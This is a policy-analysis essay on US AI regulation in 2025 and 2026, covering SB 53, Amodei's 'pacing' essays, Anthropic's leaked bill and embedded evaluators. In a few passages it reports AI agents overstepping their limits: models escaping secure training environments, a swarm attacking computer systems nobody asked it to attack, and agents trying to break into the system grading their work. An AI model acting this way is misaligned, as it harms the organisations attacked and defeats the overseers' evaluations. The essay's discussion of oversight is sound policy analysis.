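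Opposition shrank between SB 1047 and SB 53. According to the San Francisco Public Press, 165 companies and organisations had registered against SB 1047. According to the Assembly committee's summary of SB 53, two groups opposed that bill and three more would oppose it unless it changed, though some advocates may not have had time to update their positions. The drop fits either reading, because a weaker bill also gives companies less to oppose.

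SB 1047 passed the Senate by almost the same margin as SB 53, so the governor's decision made the difference. His stated reasons only partly explain why he treated the two bills differently. He criticised SB 1047 for covering only the largest models, but SB 53 uses the same measure of computing power and reserves its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. He also wrote in 2024 that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable", but the maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million.

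At least three other explanations are possible:

1. SB 53 asked less of companies. StateScoop attributes the 2024 veto to fears that the bill would drive talent and investment out of California. If this was the main reason, the cuts mattered and Anthropic's support may not have.

2. Newsom had commissioned the report behind SB 53. He had complained that SB 1047 was not based on an empirical analysis of AI systems, and rejecting his own experts' advice would have been awkward. If so, the veto itself led to the later law, and advocates should put more effort into official expert reviews.

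3. Anthropic's endorsement reassured him. This is the explanation that would most strongly support dealing with developers.

Records from the governor's office could help tell these apart. They might show whether his aides asked for the September cuts, whether he would have signed the July version, and whether anyone cited Anthropic's endorsement when advising him. Without those records, two other bills offer a rough comparison. In October 2025 Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a fairly strong bill to protect children from chatbots, and signed a weaker one, SB 243. So he may prefer lighter rules, whoever endorses them. The comparison is imperfect because, as Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #138 Part 2*, AB 1064 was drafted so broadly that it covered general products such as ChatGPT.

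The 2024 amendments failed to save SB 1047, as the appeasement reading holds, but that doesn't show that a stronger bill would have done better, since Newsom could have vetoed that too. There is also no direct evidence that dividing the industry made SB 53 possible. Amodei told Newsom in 2024 that SB 1047's burden was feasible, and Newsom still vetoed it. In 2025, Anthropic supported SB 53 more firmly than it had supported SB 1047, but SB 53 was also much less demanding.

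Massachusetts is a better test because Anthropic firmly supports a demanding bill that its main rivals oppose. Passing the requirement intact would be the best evidence so far that a split among developers helps. Its failure would be weaker evidence that a split doesn't help, because legislators could let the whole economic development bill die over something unrelated to AI. Federal proposals, including the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's leaked draft, may also change how much any of these state laws matter.

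### What opposing developers cost

A small organisation in conflict with a developer can face expensive legal demands. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, including The Midas Project and Encode, which was sponsoring SB 53. OpenAI was defending a lawsuit by Elon Musk, and TechCrunch reported that it asked the groups for communications about Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. It also asked Encode for communications about SB 53. Kwon said OpenAI had found it suspicious that several groups opposed its corporate restructuring after Musk sued. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said publicly of the subpoenas that "this doesn't seem great".

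Encode's case doesn't clearly support either friendliness or hostility toward developers. Its legislative demands were moderate, and it had helped to pass a law that a leading developer endorsed. But it had also filed a brief supporting Musk's side. The brief gave OpenAI some reason to seek information from Encode, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI would need the nonprofit's messages about a state bill. An advocacy group with a few employees has to pay lawyers whether or not such a request is reasonable, and other groups may become more cautious as a result.

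The industry also spent money on politics, but fairly little on lobbying in California. In the first half of 2025, the Computer & Communications Industry Association spent $60,000 lobbying the state's legislature and the American Innovators Network spent $40,000. These sums covered many bills. One group spent more than $50,000 over three months on digital advertisements about California politics, some of which attacked AB 1064.

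Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future, which launched with more than $100 million, chose Bores as its first target when he ran for Congress. Meta set up its own fund to resist regulation. A legislator thinking of sponsoring a bill like the RAISE Act now has to consider that they might face a well-funded campaign against them, even if companies eventually accept the bill.

In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The donation gives legislators some protection against Leading the Future that no advocacy group could have funded from small donations. It also makes part of the movement's electoral leverage depend on one of the companies the movement is trying to regulate. Legislators who expect help from that money may hesitate to propose a law that Anthropic opposes.

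## The developers' calls for slower AI in 2026 and how advocates answered

While legislators bargained over state laws, the AI companies changed what they said about the pace of AI development. In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI wanted only the option to slow down, and ControlAI predicted that their behaviour would barely change. By the end of November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asking Congress to let the government block dangerous models and to require every company to wait before using a new model to build the next one. The companies call this pacing, meaning deliberately slowing capability gains without stopping them. Advocates had to judge each statement within days, and they disagreed sharply.

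### A letter the companies helped to write

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". They worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller firms such as Thinking Machines, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research. The signatories wanted the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

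Management supported the letter, although it looked like pressure from staff. Amodei signed it, and the next day OpenAI's Sam Altman told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Employees risk little by signing something their chief executive supports, so the signatures are weaker evidence of dissent than their number suggests. The letter did not oblige any company to do anything. The signatories addressed it to Washington and said that no company could risk slowing down alone.

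Zvi Mowshowitz still called the letter the most important open letter in years and endorsed its full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. It raised his hopes partly because he had not known that such a letter could win so much support inside the companies. In June, ControlAI had advised rewarding actions and unequivocal statements, and the letter was neither. But it was public and had names attached, so anyone can quote it back to the signatories if their employers later oppose a slowdown.

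Josh Gottheimer, a congressman from New Jersey, responded early and asked for more than the signatories had. He said that OpenAI and Anthropic models had recently escaped their secure training environments and hacked real organisations. In *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), he backed the letter and used the companies' request for an option to argue for "clear, mandatory rules of the road".

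### One Saturday in September

Amodei went further on 12 September, shortly after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about AI's threat to humanity. "We must slow the pace," Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, giving two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the start of summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the system that graded their work. The economic damage was minimal, but he feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet.

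Amodei still thought that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models were too weak to behave deceptively or act on their own and researchers could not have learned much from extra time. He thought today's models were different, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. He now agreed with pause advocates' long-standing argument that safety research needs time, but he did not agree to stop. He wrote that pacing does not mean halting model training.

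His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees.

2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.

3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, especially China.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first. For the second, Amodei said the democracies could not slow down by more than their lead over China.

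The other company leaders endorsed the essay within nine hours. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct, though the details needed work. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, noted that it was not yet clear whether they agreed on what "slow" meant. Altman also promised that OpenAI would let in evaluators too. He said the company did not need to wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules to work on safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

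David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering a year earlier, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that their calls for slower AI were "just another bid for regulatory capture". Sacks, who wants few rules, and ControlAI, which wants a prohibition, had both told people to ignore what the companies said and watch what they did.

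On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that President Trump called "morally binding". It calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", but according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Sacks announced that the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord mentions future laws only vaguely, so an opponent of regulation can present it as a reason not to pass any. ControlAI's worry about empty promises applies better to the accord than to Amodei's essay, in which he asked governments to make evaluators compulsory.

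### Anthropic's leaked bill

Anthropic was also circulating a draft federal law among congressional offices, and Politico published it on 16 October. Safety advocates compared it with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) had introduced in July. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought an early version of the act did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

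In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged Anthropic's draft much weaker. The table lists the main differences.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Must meet standards and hold a licence | Certify themselves |
| Blocking a dangerous model | Easier than under Anthropic's draft | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court |
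| State laws on frontier AI | Overridden, for three years in the June version | Overridden, and states could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk |
| State laws on child safety | Kept | Kept |

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes a demanding test for blocking a model. The danger had to be foreseeable and imminent, and it had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. It also had to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. No other agency could have suspended a model.

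Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". It would have required the court to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model in use. He thought this would probably make it harder to restrict a dangerous model than it is under existing law.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, worried about the rules on evaluators, which would have let developers pay their own evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. He expected that, without licensing, evaluators would win business by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. The American fair-trade certifier had faced a similar temptation.

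The draft also had better rules than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and automated AI research, as Hashim acknowledged. But under the draft, the Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or defined what counts as a safe model. Congress would have had to pass a new law to tighten the rules, while Anthropic itself was warning of very rapid change in AI.

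#### The company's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered the critics within days. He said the wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He wanted to make it clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's capacity to shut down a model. He also said that the damage thresholds came from California law, but that it was probably time to reconsider them. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his reply at length.

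He conceded less on blocking. He thought courts should apply a real standard because halting a model is such a great power, but not a standard so high that the power is never used. Mowshowitz answered that this might suit ordinary workplace hazards but not irreversible mistakes. He wanted the government to be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards. Mowshowitz also thought Anthropic was putting its business interests ahead of safety.

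Cimino wrote that the draft differed from Amodei's essay because the ideas about pacing were so new that the company was still working out whether and how to turn them into law. That explains why the draft didn't limit the pace of AI development, but not why its other terms were weaker than those of a bill introduced three months earlier.

### Sixty days for the industry, fourteen for Anthropic

Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. He again called a pause "infeasible and undesirable", though he said Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He proposed a federal law with five elements: risk assessments by companies, mandatory outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and a government power to block the training or use of models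 that pose an unacceptable risk.

This time Amodei wanted states to be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and he wrote that a federal bill should be primarily "a floor rather than a ceiling". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz strongly agreed, and he also welcomed Amodei's view that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued for harm. Mowshowitz had praised the July letter and condemned the October draft, and now he supported two points in an essay whose general outlook he rejected. His approval depended on what the company was proposing rather than on a fixed opinion of the company.

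The speed limit would bar a company that has trained a significantly more capable model from using it to improve its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend the wait. The aim is to slow a feedback loop in which a better model speeds up AI research, which produces a still better model sooner. During the wait, the company would have to do its research with its older model, which would be slower, and would have time to study the new one.

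Anthropic will follow a milder version itself, as an experiment. It promises not to use a new model for research that improves later models' capabilities during the first 14 days after training. Amodei wants the law to require a wait four to six times as long. The promise covers only models that advance the frontier, and Anthropic can end the experiment at any time.

A company has a reason to do less alone than it asks of everyone, since a law would make its rivals wait too. But this doesn't show that 14 days is the longest Anthropic could wait on its own. An advocate could treat the trial as an opening offer and ask what would persuade the company to try 30 days.

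Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast amount of data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. Anthropic could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, instead described it as a delay to the model's release. Anthropic had also postponed some releases because its filters against misuse were not good enough.

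These delays come closer than anything else in the sequence to a company slowing itself down, and they had already begun when Amodei announced them. ControlAI's June forecast that behaviour would change little was therefore not quite right by the end of November, though how wrong it was depends on how much a six-week delay accomplishes.

#### What Amodei has since promised

In early December a critic questioned whether Anthropic would really support strong regulation, and Amodei replied in a long post on X. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), printed a translation. He admitted that the October draft overrode too much state law and should not have looked like a finished bill. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reported that he had not read the draft and that his team had gone beyond its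 task.

That excuse is awkward coming from someone who was asking the country to trust his company's judgement on the subject. The rest of the post is more useful to campaigners. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would support the five elements in his essay, and would back state and federal bills that fit its principles or try to amend them. He added that people would soon see the company keep its word. Unlike the June statements, this is a promise campaigners can test. Anthropic will have broken it if a bill containing all five elements comes before Congress and the company opposes it or lobbies to remove one.

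### How the AI Futures Project gave conditional credit

The AI Futures Project replied to the second essay the next day. Its reply comes close to the careful praise that people like Johnston recommend. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) commended Amodei for setting out his thoughts publicly and said the group supported his proposals on risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. Lifland also agreed that the government should be able to block models. He thought the government would sometimes judge badly, but that companies could not weigh the public's interest against their own.

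Then he used the group's forecasting model to estimate how much time each delay would gain. His two milestones were the point at which AI fully automates AI research and the later point at which it can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
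| Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it continued throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are the middle values of wide ranges. The first row is based on the generous assumption that the law takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The effect grows between the two milestones because the wait applies again to each new generation.

Lifland's model suggested that the six-week delay to pretraining would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thought this was a slight underestimate. Anthropic's researchers can go on improving their methods while they wait, so most of the progress continues. Amodei had called six weeks "very substantial" in a race between companies that are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, since a delay can set a company back a good deal commercially and still do little to slow the technology.

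Lifland disagreed strongly with Amodei about what should happen next. Amodei had written that the right choices could make the risks very small, and he said little about international agreement. Lifland thought a slowdown would need to last many years, which is much longer than America's lead over China. He wanted the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate a slowdown with Beijing. If talks failed and China was determined to race, he thought American companies should resume as slowly as they could without losing.

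The two also disagreed about how to pace AI development. Amodei preferred to block models whose safeguards had not kept up with their abilities, while Lifland wanted to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap doesn't require judging whether a particular model is safe, which Lifland doubted anyone can yet do reliably.

#### What this kind of credit can do

Anthropic would find it hard to misuse this praise in an advertisement, because an estimate of two or three days and a demand for a pause appear close to it. A journalist who quoted only the subtitle, "A step in the right direction, but not far enough", would still represent the reply fairly. Lifland also recommends a longer waiting period, so the company knows which change would earn more approval.

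Lifland's reply has two weaknesses. It commended Anthropic for writing an essay, so ControlAI could fairly say that the group had again praised words rather than actions. It also offered no assurance, because the AI Futures Project had no protest to call off and did not say what it would do if Anthropic lengthened the wait or abandoned it. A company can learn from the reply what a knowledgeable critic values, but has little reason to act on it.

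Amodei's essay contains some evidence that credit can change companies. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few people do this, he says, other companies nearly always become much more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz liked the idea, though he suspected that some candidates name a practice to show that they would fit in. This is Johnston's argument applied to hiring, but here the rival company has just lost an engineer it wanted. A compliment from an advocacy group doesn't put the same pressure on a company unless staff, customers or legislators act on it.

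### Critics who refused

Others gave Anthropic little or no credit. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that Amodei's proposals had been poorly received outside the company. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, had compared Amodei's first essay to driving towards the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. After the second essay, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that he should have said 85 instead of 50.

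Häggström assumed, optimistically by his own account, that after self-improvement takes off, AI will need six more generations of Claude to reach the level that worries him. A 14-day delay for each generation would add up to 84 days. Lifland's forecast has a shorter total delay, presumably because a company keeps doing other work during each wait. But Häggström thinks the number hardly matters, because developers who can't tell how close they are to the dangerous level have to stop.

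PauseAI, ControlAI and MIRI also want a halt or a prohibition, which both of Amodei's essays explicitly reject. These groups may benefit from the companies' 2026 admissions about the danger, which they can show to legislators, rather than from the measures the companies offered.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, a scholar of politics and the internet, objected to letting Amodei set the pace of AI development, though he accepted that Amodei has a conscience and believes what he writes. Karpf argued that all the proposals suited Anthropic and that the company would revise them when they got in its way. He noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay listing the company's shares. Karpf wanted public agencies to decide the pace, and cited the former regulator Lina Khan's view that the Federal Trade Commission could already be much tougher on AI companies.

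The leaked draft appeared a month later and gave his prediction some support. Karpf went too far when he wrote that Amodei wanted the industry to regulate itself, because the September essay asked governments to impose evaluators on every frontier developer. But his stronger point still holds. An executive can sincerely want regulation and still prefer rules his own company already meets, so advocates need to decide for themselves what the rules should be.

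On 12 November, nonprofits including Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reported that the plaintiffs relied on California's laws against unfair business practices and cited company leaders' warnings about the threat to humanity.

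Johnston had feared that using executives' admissions against them would teach them to stay quiet. So far Amodei has not gone quiet. He published a longer list of dangers and remedies less than three weeks after the suit. But he had already said most of it in September, so silence would have gained him little. The lawsuit could still make other executives, or their lawyers, more careful about what they put in writing.

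### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic promised in the September essay to let in evaluators, and acted on this within five weeks. It was the only promise in the essay that Anthropic made without waiting for anyone else. Amodei compared the arrangement to banking supervisors who work inside the banks they watch. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, so they could check how a company trains a model as well as the finished model. He called this access the key step for verifying any promise about pace. For example, people outside Anthropic can't tell whether its researchers leave a new model alone for 14 days, but someone with employee-like access might be able to.

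Control over publication determines how much the public learns from evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said in October that it had given six METR staff this access. The company cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. By the end of November, SecureBio and Accenture were also working inside the company as evaluators, according to Johnson.

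OpenAI followed in mid-November, as Altman had promised. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. The scope may matter more than the redactions, because an evaluator can tell readers that a company removed a passage but may never learn about a problem in a part of the business it has not agreed to examine.

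Karpf had predicted in September that such evaluators would not be independent. Banks accept supervisors because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asked who would pay the evaluators, since Anthropic was advertising entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He thought an evaluator doing similar work at the next desk for a fifth of the money would eventually apply to join the company. He expected the evaluators' relationship with the company to resemble the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's with Enron, the energy company whose fraud it failed to expose.

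The companies' publication rules don't address this sign of absorption, which concerns funding and jobs. It would help to pay evaluators from a public fund and to bar them from joining a company for some years after inspecting it. Both terms would work better in a law than in a contract that the developer can decline to renew. The AI Futures Project and Amodei both want the law to require embedded evaluators, so advocates could press for these terms without first having to win the argument for the requirement itself.

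METR and Apollo Research had mostly wanted access and the freedom to publish, and in two months they got a good deal of both from the two leading companies. This did not require a treaty, and each company could see the other doing the same. Advocates had made no comparable progress on the hardest demands, such as a cap on computing power or a pause.

### What moved the companies

Amodei gave two reasons, faster progress and the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. Anthropic had already written about self-improvement in June without calling for a slowdown, so the incidents probably explain some of the new urgency. But they cannot be the whole explanation, because a frightened company could have slowed down without publishing a legislative programme. Incidents also don't always persuade the company responsible. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings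 months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

That report is also evidence against giving staff too much credit. More than 1,000 signatures must have made it easier for executives to call for pacing, and harder to dismiss it as an outsiders' cause, but OpenAI had helped write the letter. The resignation at Anthropic, just before Amodei's essay, came closer to dissent that requires personal sacrifice. Only people at Anthropic could say whether it changed anything in the essay.

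Public opinion was hostile. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found in October that 64% of American adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought development was too slow. The poll came out after a month of alarming statements from industry executives, so it partly measures the effect of those statements. Voters had also turned against data centres for reasons unrelated to extinction, such as electricity bills, and an executive who wanted to win back the public might reasonably have talked about those bills instead of slowing AI development.

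Fear of a harsher law fits the timing better. Amodei's first essay appeared 52 days before the midterm elections. Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced AI, and other legislators wanted the House to stay in session to deal with the threat. Berkowitz suggested that a public commitment to safety might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others. The leaked draft supports him. It would have stopped states from suspending models and required the federal government to go to court, protections that a company afraid only of its own technology would have had less reason to request.

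Anthropic may also have feared arbitrary treatment. Hashim thought the draft was the work of a company that the Trump administration had targeted and that wanted to protect itself. Self-protection is a more sympathetic motive than profit, but it leads to the same weak blocking power. Commercial interest is harder to isolate. A slower race would suit whichever company was ahead, as Karpf pointed out, and Anthropic was ahead. But the delays to its models presumably cost it some revenue, and Altman put off OpenAI's share listing, saying the company had too much safety work to do, though OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors and so had other ways to raise money.

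Advocates can claim some influence over the ideas. The AI Futures Project had written about waiting periods before Amodei proposed one, and he introduced it as an existing "promising proposal", though he did not say whose. On 4 September, in a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the sponsors of the state AI laws asked the companies to coordinate until safety work had overtaken the race for capability. Amodei's second step is similar, but it came only eight days later, and he may well have been drafting it already.

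Anthropic's handling of the leaked draft is the best evidence of pressure working. Within days, the company promised to rewrite part of it. Six weeks later, Amodei wanted a floor rather than a ceiling, and he then admitted that the original went too far. The critics who brought this about were mostly policy specialists who could point to particular clauses. Some were furious, and nobody offered Anthropic a truce, but they had an alternative to offer legislators, the FRONTIER Act.

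The elections also make this explanation less certain. Democrats won the House in November, and their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had said in September that regulating AI would be a priority for a new majority. Their win made a bill overriding strong state laws less likely to pass, so Anthropic gave up less by abandoning the idea. If the critics changed the company's position, and not just its estimate of what Congress would accept, the next bill text it gives legislators will probably leave states free to suspend a dangerous model.
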